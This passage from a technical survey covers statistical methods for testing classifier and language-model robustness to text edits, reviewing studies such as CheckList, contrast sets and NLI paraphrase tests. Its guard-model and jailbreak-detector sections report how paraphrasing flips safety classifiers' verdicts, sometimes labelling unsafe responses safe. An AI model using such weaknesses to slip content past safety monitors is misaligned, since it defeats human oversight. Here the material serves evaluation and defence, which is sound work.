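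Rauba and colleagues also apply the test to two kinds of edit. In prompts about a patient's risk of heart disease, control edits changed details such as the patient's name, and target edits changed facts that should alter the recommendation, such as cholesterol. The false positive rate is the share of control edits with a significant result, and the true positive rate is the share of target edits with one. The best model was Phi-3 if the tester would accept a false positive rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B at 5%. Both are small models from 2023 or 2024. Rauba and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method, and it is only weak evidence about the models themselves.

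Testing many types of edit produces false alarms. With 20 types that have no effect and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64% if the tests are independent. Rauba and colleagues suggest dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers less strict corrections and applies them to every comparison, so the user cannot correct only the ones that look interesting.

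Repeating runs does not remove the need for a placebo edit. The tester can report the flip rates for both the targeted edit and the placebo, with a confidence interval for the difference.

### Testing a change in accuracy

Accuracy before and after an edit comes from the same texts, so the tester should compare the results pair by pair. McNemar's test does this using only the pairs on which correctness changed. If an edit breaks b answers and repairs c, the statistic is

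χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 texts right, and an edit makes 60 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, and the statistic is 20² / 100 = 4, which is just significant. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate groups of 1,000 texts would give a p-value of about 0.15. The paired test is more powerful because it removes the noise from the 900 texts whose correctness did not change.

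When the edit makes 50 correct answers wrong and 50 wrong answers correct, the statistic is zero and the p-value is 1. The test finds no evidence of a change in accuracy, even though 10% of the answers changed.

McNemar's test requires the tester to record which output belongs to which text. In one comparison in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), the researchers kept the result for each of 5,000 problems but had not matched the results between conditions. They could only compare averages from three runs of each condition, and they acknowledge that a paired test would have been stronger and needed no further model calls.

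### Many edits are not many texts

Programs can produce twenty edits of a text as easily as one, and it is tempting to treat 100 texts with 20 edits each as 2,000 independent observations. But if a classifier flips on one edit of an ambiguous complaint, it is likely to flip on others. If each text has m edits and the correlation between flips within a text is r, the number of independent pairs that would give the same precision is

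effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r = 0.3, the 2,000 pairs provide about as much information as 300 independent pairs. If the flip rate is 5%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, but a calculation that ignores the correlation gives about 1 point.

| Texts | Edits per text | Pairs | Worth about (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 227 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 299 |
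| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 326 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 909 |

If results for edits of the same text have a correlation of 0.3, 100 texts cannot give an effective sample size above about 333 (100 / 0.3), however many edits are made to each. For a test with 2,000 edited texts, making five edits to each of 400 texts gives about three times the effective sample size of making twenty edits to each of 100. More edits per text are useful mainly for learning which edits cause trouble.

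The correlation is usually unknown, but the tester can resample whole texts to get a valid interval without estimating the correlation. A program draws 100 texts at random from the 100, allowing repeats, keeps all the edits of each text it draws, and calculates the flip rate. It repeats this several thousand times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the flip rates is the 95% confidence interval. Kaplan used this method with 30 questions in six wordings each. *StrictPRMBench* replaced some of its earlier intervals because they were based on resampling individual pairs, even though the same questions appeared in several pairs.

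Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to wording. According to Tran, wording accounted for up to half of the variation. The larger the share that comes from the texts themselves, the less information each further edit of the same text adds.

### When no output changes

The earlier estimate for city swaps, where 300 draws without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, follows from a general rule. If the true flip rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

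upper bound = 3 / n

with 95% confidence. No flips in 1,000 independent pairs is therefore compatible with a true flip rate of up to 0.3%.

With several edits per text and no flips, the safe choice for n is the number of texts. For 100 texts with 20 edits each, this gives an upper bound of 3/100, or 3%, on the share of texts with at least one flip among their 20 edits. The average flip rate cannot be higher than that share. Counting all 2,000 pairs would wrongly treat them as independent and give 3/2,000, or 0.15%. The effective sample size of 300 would give 1%, but it depends on the correlation between flips, which cannot be estimated when there are none.

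### "No significant difference" is not invariance

A small test will rarely find a significant difference between two conditions. Suppose a tester edits 50 texts, and the edits make six correct answers wrong and two wrong answers correct. Accuracy has fallen by 8 points, but an exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.29. The 90% confidence interval for the accuracy change runs from about −17 points to +1, so this result does not show that the classifier is invariant to the edit.

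Stating how small an effect the test could have found can make a non-significant result informative. Kaplan reports the smallest change that the procedure would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions, this was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, but up to 11 points for a model that gave it 63% of the time. Halving the smallest detectable change requires four times as many questions.

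To show that a change is small, the tester has to reverse the burden of proof. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a margin ε in one direction or the other. The two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, tests each direction separately. For an estimated difference d with standard error SE, both of these conditions must hold at the 5% level in a large sample:

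(d + ε) / SE > 1.645 and (ε − d) / SE > 1.645

The first test rules out a fall of ε or more, and the second rules out a rise of ε or more. Both pass exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −ε and +ε. The test on 50 texts fails for any margin ε below about 17 points.

The number of texts needed for such a test depends on q, the share of texts on which correctness changes. For an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within ε, the tester needs this many independent texts:

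n = 8.56 × q / ε²

This assumes that the true difference is zero; if it is not, the tester needs more texts. With q = 10%, a margin of 2 points requires about 2,140 texts, and a margin of 1 point requires about 8,560. Singh uses 6.18 in place of 8.56, which gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing. Both have to pass, however, and the chance of that is only about 60%.

The same data can show both a statistically significant difference and equivalence within a chosen margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compares language models on puzzles in English and Korean, and four models showed a significant difference between the languages on McNemar's test. The differences were at most 4.8 points, so all four models also passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. Whether their performance in the two languages counts as equal depends on whether a difference of 5 points matters.

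The tester should therefore base the margin on how the classifier will be used, and set it before seeing the results. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) justifies a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because it is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and smaller than typical disagreement between annotators. It also reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had declared a margin in advance.

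Equivalent accuracy does not show invariance either. In the example with 50 broken and 50 repaired answers, the 90% confidence interval for the accuracy change is ±1.6 points, so the result passes an equivalence test with a 2-point margin even though one label in ten has changed. A tester who wants to claim invariance should set a limit for the flip rate itself. Because a flip rate cannot be negative, only an upper bound is needed. If 10 of 1,000 independent pairs flip, the 95% upper bound is about 1.7%, which supports a claim that the rate is below 2%.

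An equivalence result is desirable only if the output should have stayed the same. In *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o review 508 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, then review versions of them with specific flaws. They compared the two sets of scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired scores tend to move in one direction, and with TOST, an equivalence test, using margins of 0.5 for the 1-to-4 scores and 1.0 for the 1-to-10 overall score.

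One set of edits removed essential technical details from the papers, which should have lowered the soundness score. The average change in that score was 0.00 to two decimal places, and TOST confirmed equivalence. This is stronger evidence of insensitivity than a non-significant fall would have been. The equivalence margin of 0.5 is generous, since a shift that large would require, for example, half of the papers to lose a full point. But the measured average is so close to zero that this hardly matters. Rises and falls on individual papers could still have cancelled out in the average, which the absolute shift would have revealed.

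The same edits did produce a statistically significant fall in the presentation score, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model mistook missing methods for poor writing. But the average change also rounds to 0.00, so it is too small to support much of a conclusion about how the model reviews papers.

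## Experiments with edits that should leave the label unchanged

Researchers have used label-preserving edits to test sentiment services, inference models, guard models and prompted language models. Published flip rates range from less than 0.1% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from which texts the researchers chose and how they counted flips.

### CheckList's results for sentiment and question pairs

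In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on sentiment services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and on BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on film reviews. They got similar results from the services in April 2020. All five systems are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The table gives failure rates in percent. An invariance test counted as a failure only if the prediction changed and the probability shifted by more than 0.1, so the flip rates were at least as high as the failure rates shown.

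| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: replace neutral words | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Invariance: add a random link or handle | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Invariance: swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Invariance: change a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Invariance: change a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
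| Directional: add a positive phrase | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Negation: "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

Adding random links changed about a quarter of Amazon's predictions, twice as many as replacing neutral words did. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe the services as sensitive to names, but the evidence for that is weaker. Replacing a neutral word, such as "the" with "our", serves as a rough control. For Google, it caused failures on 16.2% of tweets, compared with 20.8% for changing locations and 15.1% for changing people's names. Much of the apparent sensitivity to names may therefore be sensitivity to replacing any word.

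Failure rates were much higher on the negation tests, and failure was nearly total when the negation came at the end of a sentence. No invariance test had a failure rate above 25%, so a tester who ran only those tests would have missed the problem with negation. The rates are not strictly comparable, because the negation tests used template sentences with known labels and counted every wrong label.

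The problem also didn't show up in accuracy on held-out data. BERT was right on 91.5% of the film-review sentences that contained a negation, yet it misclassified 84.8% of the sentences with a negation at the end.

In the directional tests, Google's scores often became more positive after an insult was added. BERT passed every time, but perhaps only because its scores did not change.

The question-pair models allow a cleaner comparison because the same kind of edit can either preserve or change the correct label. Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to decide whether two questions are duplicates. Changing a name in both questions should not change the label, but BERT failed on 11.8% of pairs and RoBERTa on 9.4%. When the name is changed in only one question, the correct label is "not duplicate", and the failure rates were 35.1% and 30.1%. Both models were about three times as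 likely to miss a relevant name change as to react to an irrelevant one.

Two user studies examined whether CheckList helps people find faults. In one, the team responsible for Microsoft's sentiment service spent five hours devising about 30 tests, roughly half of them invariance or directional tests, and running about 20. Although the service had already been through many rounds of testing and repair, the team found new bugs. It also thought of cases that Ribeiro and colleagues had not, such as the hashtag "#IHateYou" and the implicit negation in "I wish it was good".

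In the second study, 18 people with experience in language processing each spent two hours testing the BERT question-pair model. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those who had CheckList's list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had its templates and word suggestions found 6.2. Most of the benefit came from the list, which took very little effort to provide. The templates mainly increased the number of examples per test, from 5 to 198. Participants wrote only minimum functionality tests, so the study did not measure the value of invariance tests.

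### Inference models that contradict themselves

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested six inference models that developers had fine-tuned on MNLI, a large inference dataset. For each model, they followed these steps:

1. Keep only the premise–hypothesis pairs that the model labels correctly.
2. Ask another language model, Flan-T5-XL, to reword the hypothesis.
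3. Accept a rewording only if the tested model judges that the old and new hypotheses entail each other.
4. Collect five accepted rewordings, and count the pair as a failure if any of them changes the label.

On MNLI, 12.9% of pairs failed on average. The rate was 16.5% on SNLI, another inference dataset, and between 41% and 48.5% on the three parts of ANLI, a much harder dataset.

The ANLI figures are weak evidence about rewording in particular. The models were right on only 27% to 53% of the original ANLI pairs, and guessing among three labels would give about 33%. Many of the correct predictions that entered the test must therefore have been lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn.

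Each of the "performance degradations" in the abstract is the share of pairs on which at least one of five rewordings caused a flip, not a fall in accuracy. On MNLI, the average flip rate for a single rewording could therefore be anywhere from 2.6% to 12.9%.

Arakelyan and colleagues also report that more than half of the label changes went to the logical opposite, from entailment to contradiction or the reverse. That claim depends on their strict measure, which includes every change from neutral because neutral has no opposite. Among MNLI pairs that started as entailment, 13.4% changed label, but only 2.8% changed to contradiction. Among pairs that started as contradiction, 11.2% changed label, and 3.7% changed to entailment. Most label changes in these two groups were therefore to neutral.

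The model being tested can be used to check the paraphrases if the goal is to test its consistency. If it predicts that two hypotheses entail each other, and that the premise entails one of them, it should also predict that the premise entails the other. If it doesn't, its predictions are inconsistent, even if the paraphrase is bad.

However, the flip shows oversensitivity only if people would accept the paraphrase as equivalent to the original. Arakelyan and colleagues report that two annotators checked 100 pairs of hypotheses and that 99% were equivalent, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94. These figures are hard to reconcile. If both annotators accepted 99 pairs, kappa would be 1 if both rejected the last pair and 0 if only one did. A kappa of 0.94 would fit if 99% was the rate of agreement and the annotators had rejected nine or ten pairs. Each hypothesis had five rewordings, so if even 9%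 of rewordings were bad and the errors were independent, about 38% of hypotheses would have at least one bad rewording. Some of the failures could then be correct responses to a changed meaning.

Each model was also tested on a different set of paraphrases, because each was used to select its own, so small differences between models mean little. The larger difference between BART and DistilBART, a compressed version of BART, is still suggestive. DistilBART was only 3 points less accurate on MNLI but failed on 16.8% of pairs, compared with 12.4% for BART.

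### Guard models under paraphrase

The wording of a response should not affect a guard model's verdict if the content stays the same. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested this on a small and a large version of each of three open guard models. Each version scores responses from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with a threshold of 0.5.

Pinneri and Louizos used Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, to generate the responses from prompts in the hate-speech dataset ToxiGen, to paraphrase those responses, and to check which paraphrases kept the meaning. They counted a response as flipped if at least one accepted paraphrase received a different label. They sorted the responses into three bins by the original's score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more).

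| Guard model | Unsafe bin | Ambiguous bin | Safe bin | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 1B | 75.00% | 76.92% | 0.80% | 50.91% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 50.00% | 83.33% | 0.25% | 44.53% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.71% | 48.58% | 0.77% | 28.36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.00% | 23.55% | 0.06% | 27.87% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.12% | 51.35% | 0.49% | 34.99% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.90% | 50.00% | 0.58% | 29.82% |

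The average weights every bin equally, however many responses it holds. Pinneri and Louizos do not report the counts, but the rates imply that the bins differ greatly in size. A bin with a rate of 0.06% must hold at least about 1,500 responses, because one flip in a smaller bin would give a higher rate. The same model's unsafe bin, with a rate of 60%, could hold as few as 5 responses, 3 of which flipped.

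Suppose LLaMA Guard 8B had 16 responses in the unsafe bin, 12 in the ambiguous bin and 1,600 in the safe bin. The published rates would then correspond to 8, 10 and 4 flips, or 22 flips in 1,628 responses (1.4%), while the average of the three bins' rates would still be 44.53%. The average therefore does not measure how often verdicts change overall. The separate rates are useful because the most harmful error may be a paraphrased unsafe response being labeled safe.

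In an experiment in the same paper, temperature scaling reduced the average for ShieldGemma 2B from 34.99% to 1.00%. Pinneri and Louizos explain in an appendix that no labels changed. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by a constant. A constant above 1 moves scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so it cannot create or remove a flip. The average fell because the scaling moved stable responses from the outer bins into the ambiguous one, where they lowered the proportion of flips.

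The quality of the paraphrases is also uncertain. Pinneri and Louizos say their judge was over 90% precise on pairs with high similarity. But on a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent at the cut-off they adopted for "same meaning". Precision reached 92% only when they kept just the judge's most confident judgements, which left 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

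The share of bad paraphrases in the guard-model test was probably lower than 36%, because most paraphrases are intended to keep the meaning. On the similarity test, the judge accepted 57% of the equivalent pairs and about 10% of the others. At those rates, if 80% of the paraphrases were good, about 4% of the accepted ones would be bad. The share could be higher, because a subtly wrong paraphrase is harder to reject than an unrelated sentence. Even a small share can affect the results, since one bad paraphrase is enough to make a response count as flipped.

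Some published examples change the meaning or tone. In one, the original says that people "are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions", and the paraphrase says "They should go back to their own country." LLaMA Guard 8B's score fell from 0.50 to 0.02. Since the paraphrase is a familiar anti-immigrant phrase, the lower score may be right.

The refusals that Pinneri and Louizos checked by hand give better evidence, because a polite refusal should be safe however it is worded. LLaMA Guard 8B gave each wording an average score above 0.95 across prompts. In rare cases, though, a wording scored far lower. For at least one prompt, "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" scored 0.98 lower than a standard refusal.

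### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores. If the n paraphrases have scores p₁, …, pₙ and p̂ is a target calculated from them, training minimises

loss = (1/n) Σᵢ | pᵢ − p̂ |

This formula doesn't use the true label, so a model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of zero. The choice of target therefore matters a lot.

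The simplest training target is the mean score across the paraphrases. If four paraphrases score 0.95 and one scores 0.10, the mean is 0.78, and training pulls the low score above the threshold. Pinneri and Louizos found that this target often gave the lowest flip rates, but partly because it pushed scores towards "safe". Some models had no responses left in the confidently unsafe bin. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of responses with human safety labels, fell by about 1%.

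Their preferred target depends on the shape of the scores. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th, and if the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. In the example with one low score, the target would be 0.95, which is higher than the mean, so the method is cautious mainly when the outliers are high. Accuracy rose for five of the six models, and the average gain was about 1.6 percentage points. (The 2.5% in the abstract is a relative gain.)

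The abstract also reports a 58% reduction in variability across paraphrases, which matches the average relative fall in the three-bin flip rate. That measure has the weaknesses already described, and four of the six averages reported after training differ from the mean of their three bins. The differences are small for the two ShieldGemma models but larger for LLaMA Guard 8B (24.66% reported, 27.84% from the bins) and Granite Guardian 8B (9.14% reported, 5.27% from the bins).

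Splitting the responses at the threshold of 0.5 avoids the shifting bins in the middle and gives a less favourable picture.

| Guard model | Flips when the original scored below 0.5, before → after training | Flips when it scored 0.5 or more, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 3 1B | 79.5% → 36.8% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 59.1% → 50.0% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4% → 46.8% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
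| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7% → 65.4% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% → 33.8% | 0.8% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% → 35.7% | 1.1% → 1.8% |

Training reduced flips among responses that the models had labelled unsafe, but increased them among those labelled safe in five of the six models. If most responses were labelled safe, the total number of flips may have risen. For example, if LLaMA Guard 8B labelled 22 responses unsafe and 1,606 safe both before and after training, its flips would rise from about 22 to about 37. But training also moves some responses across the threshold, so only the actual counts could show whether the total rose.

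Pinneri and Louizos also tested paraphrases in styles that the training had not included: Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. The benefit of training carried over only partly to these styles, as most flip rates fell but 4 of the 18 rose. Three of the four were in the safe bin, including Granite Guardian 8B's, which rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

ShieldGemma 2B had the lowest reported average after training, at 6.54%, but its accuracy on BeaverTails was 49%, close to random guessing. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell for four models but rose for both Granite Guardian models, from 0.047 to 0.089 for the smaller one.

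### False alarms on harmless paraphrases

A classifier can also misclassify every wording of a harmless message. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026), a workshop contribution available only as an abstract, reports how often five safety classifiers rejected paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, they rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases, depending on the classifier.

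These are false positive rates, not flip rates. A classifier that rejects 92% of harmless paraphrases may also reject the originals, in which case its labels are wrong but the paraphrasing didn't change them. The rates are probably lower for everyday messages, because the prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Punjabi then set a separate threshold for each prompt. The method assumes that the scores of a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, so if there are no ties, each is equally likely to be the highest. With 9 paraphrases, the prompt's score has a 1 in 10 chance of ranking first. A rule that flags a prompt only when it ranks first would therefore raise a false alarm on at most 10% of harmless prompts, whichever classifier is used.

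Recalibration lowered the false positive rate to 11–23%, but it also lowered the detection rate for harmful prompts from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers detected only 10–14% of harmful prompts, so they flagged harmful prompts about as rarely as harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 detected 42%.

Punjabi presents the method as a way to tell which classifiers have learned to ignore paraphrasing. Going by the abstract, though, the fall in detection could come from the calibration rule as well as from the classifiers. If each threshold is set using paraphrases of the prompt under test, a perfectly invariant classifier would give a harmful prompt and its paraphrases the same high score. The prompt would not stand out, so the rule would rarely flag it.

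### Language models that classify by prompt

The largest set of results for prompted models covers GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, all from 2023 or 2024. Cho and colleagues ran about 550,000 groups of tests on them, based on 36 relations. The average failure rate was 18%, and GPT-4 had the lowest, at 14%. Failure rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

These rates include the false alarms that Cho and colleagues found when they checked violations by hand. If 62% of all violations were real, as in the sample, the average rate of real failures would be about 11%. This correction is rough because the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task, according to *LLMORPH*. The tests also covered question answering and extracting facts from text, where different outputs can both be acceptable, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out.

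Newer models can be much more stable. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) prompted models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to approve or deny requests with and without added narrative content. Only 194 of 6,734 decisions (2.9%) changed. Of those, 106 went from approval to denial and 88 went the other way, a split that chance could easily produce. The models ran at a setting that makes outputs partly random, so the narrative may not have caused all 194 changes.

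Some rewording has little effect on small models too. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, tested four on 100 items from each of three health datasets. One task was to classify tweets as for, against or neutral towards COVID-19 vaccines. Replacing medical terms with everyday ones lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points across the datasets. On the tweets, the change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. This is a mild test, since the program replaced only terms in a fixed vocabulary, and many tweets may contain few of them.

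Adding a false health claim, marked as unsupported, to the prompt had a larger effect, lowering average accuracy by 7.2 points. On the vaccine tweets, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 73% to 54%. The tweets' stance had not changed, so these drops are faults. The experiment had no placebo, such as a true or irrelevant sentence of the same length, so the drops may not be due to the claim being false.

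Zhao and Yang say that the confidence intervals before and after adding the claim do not overlap, but their results show overlap for three of the four models. The effect is still statistically significant for at least two of those three. GPT-4.1-nano got 24 fewer of its 300 items right, and about 58 of its predictions flipped. Even if every flip changed whether the answer was correct, McNemar's statistic would be about 24²/58, or 9.9, well above the 3.84 needed for significance. The same calculation gives about 5.6 for Qwen2.5-7B.

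Rewording the instructions can affect the labels more than rewording the text. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) used a language model to label work tasks as exposed or not exposed to automation. GPT-5.4 then wrote three new versions of the instructions, keeping the definitions and numerical thresholds. The new labels matched the original ones on 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of tasks.

The three new versions of the instructions produced ratings that were closer to one another than to the original ratings. On a finer scale of exposure, 99.8% of tasks stayed within one level across all three versions, while 96% to 98% were within one level of their original rating. GPT-5.4 may have shifted the instructions in the same direction each time, so paraphrases from one editor are not independent tests.

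*Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) found that reordering the answer options or restructuring the prompt changed labels assigned by every model tested, even one with 405 billion parameters.

Results for probes should be interpreted with the same care. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes a probe for honesty in language models. The probe's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was nearly 1 on familiar data but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions.

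The paraphrased questions were also new to the probe, so rewording may not be the cause. Swapping words, restructuring sentences and back-translation all gave almost the same result (AUCs of 0.59, 0.59 and 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B). If rewording were the cause, heavier rewording should usually lower the AUC more. Running the probe on the same new questions in their original wording would separate the two explanations.

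## Experiments with edits that should change the output

Reversing the verdict of a film review is harder to automate than adding a typing error, because someone has to know what the new label will be. People therefore wrote the first large collections of label-changing edits by hand. Later researchers automated such edits by swapping in antonyms, and others scrambled texts until no label seemed to fit.

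### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. The edits were written by language-processing researchers who knew the datasets well, and most had helped to create them. A typical edit took one to three minutes, which gives an estimate of about one person-week for 1,000 examples. Film reviews took longer: three people spent a combined total of about 70 hours editing and checking 588 reviews, or about seven minutes per review. At that rate, 1,000 reviews would take one person about three weeks.

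In one negative review, the writer had high hopes for a film despite "a bad review in the paper", was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end". The editor changed "tolerant" to "amused" and "sick" to "happy", which made the review positive. The edit kept the phrase "a bad review in the paper", so a classifier that relies on the word "bad" would wrongly label the new version negative.

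The table shows results for four of the datasets, in percent. The last column is contrast consistency, the share of sets in which the model labelled every text correctly, including the original.

| Dataset and task | Model | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on edited texts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is the film review positive? | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM: does the comment support the claim? | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
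| BoolQ: is the answer to the question yes or no? | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES: which event came first? | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |

People did almost as well on the edited texts as on the originals. Researchers who had not written the edits scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. On PERSPECTRUM, they scored 91.5% on the original texts and 90.3% on the edited ones.

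For the film reviews, the fall in accuracy understates how often BERT failed to change its label after an edit. Each set has two reviews with opposite labels, so a model that gets exactly one right has given both the same label. If the 93.8% refers to the same 488 originals, the figures imply that BERT almost never got both reviews wrong and gave both the same label in about 22% of pairs. That label was right only for the original in 16% of pairs and only for the edited review in the other 6%. These 6% partly offset the 16%, so accuracy fell by only about 10 points, even though BERT missed the change in about 17% of the reviews it had originally labelled correctly.

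Consistency is not comparable across the datasets because their sets differ in size. The BoolQ sets contain about six texts on average, which makes them harder to pass. But RoBERTa's errors on BoolQ were concentrated in some of the sets, so it passed more than the 17% or so expected if the errors had been independent and the sets equally large.

Some edits in the MATRES sets do not change the label. For example, moving "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to the front of a sentence does not change which event came first. The model classified 66.5% of texts correctly after edits to the order of events and 60.0% after edits to words such as "before" and "once". Gardner and colleagues interpret this as a difference in ability, but with roughly 200 and 100 examples, the gap could easily be due to chance.

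### Revisions by crowd workers

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to make similar edits. The workers had to revise each review so that the opposite label applied, keep it coherent and change nothing unnecessary. Each revision took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65. The researchers read every revised review and rejected about 2%.

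The revised reviews differ from contrast sets mainly in purpose. Kaushik and colleagues wanted training data as well as test data, because a classifier trained on two versions of a review, one praising a horror film and the other panning it, cannot use the genre to predict the sentiment. Gardner and colleagues wanted contrast sets only for testing. They also preferred experts to crowd workers because, they argued, it is hard to explain to outsiders what a dataset is meant to test. Their film-review set contains new edits of the same reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers had revised.

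A BiLSTM trained on 1,707 original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of the original test reviews but only 55.7% of the revised ones, not much better than guessing. BERT's accuracy fell less. If both BiLSTM accuracies cover the same pairs of reviews, the model could have given both versions the same label in anywhere from 24% to 65% of pairs. The exact share depends on how much its errors on the two versions overlapped, which a consistency score would have measured.

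The revised reviews also had patterns of their own. A BiLSTM trained on revised reviews scored 89.1% on other revised reviews and 62.5% on originals. Revised reviews were therefore easier to classify for a model that had seen similar ones, perhaps because the workers reused the same few devices. Kaushik and colleagues list eight, including hints of sarcasm, phrases such as "supposed to be" and changed star ratings. Part of the fall from 79.3% to 55.7% may reflect unfamiliar text rather than insensitivity to the edits. Training on both kinds of review brought accuracy to 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revised reviews.

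The revisions of SNLI, the inference dataset, isolate insensitivity better. In one version, workers changed the correct label by rewriting the premise and leaving the hypothesis as it was. A model that uses only the hypothesis will give the same answer as before, so every prediction that was correct becomes wrong. BERT received both sentences in training and testing, but its accuracy still fell by more than 30 points on pairs with revised premises.

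One revision tests only one of many ways to reverse a text's label. Kaushik and colleagues compared two workers' revisions of each film review. On average, both workers had changed 25.5% of the word positions that either had changed, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) describes the same problem mathematically. It represents an edit as a vector that shifts a text's features, some of which determine the label while others are merely correlated with it. An ideal edit changes only the features that determine the label, but workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of these. A classifier that responds to changed adjectives could then pass the test even though it would miss a changed star rating.

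### Training for stability under synonyms

Chen and colleagues used automatic edits to test whether making a classifier ignore synonyms also makes it ignore antonyms. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI in the ordinary way, and again with a method called SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training. They then ran two searches on texts that each model had labelled correctly:

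- The **synonym search** could replace any number of words and succeeded if the label changed.
- The **antonym search** could replace one word with an antonym and succeeded if the label stayed the same.

A successful synonym search is meant to show oversensitivity, while a successful antonym search is meant to show insensitivity. Both rates measure the share of texts on which a search succeeded, so they are likely to be higher than the failure rates for random swaps.

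| Model and training | Accuracy | Synonym search succeeded | Antonym search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, contrastive | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
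| RoBERTa, contrastive | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

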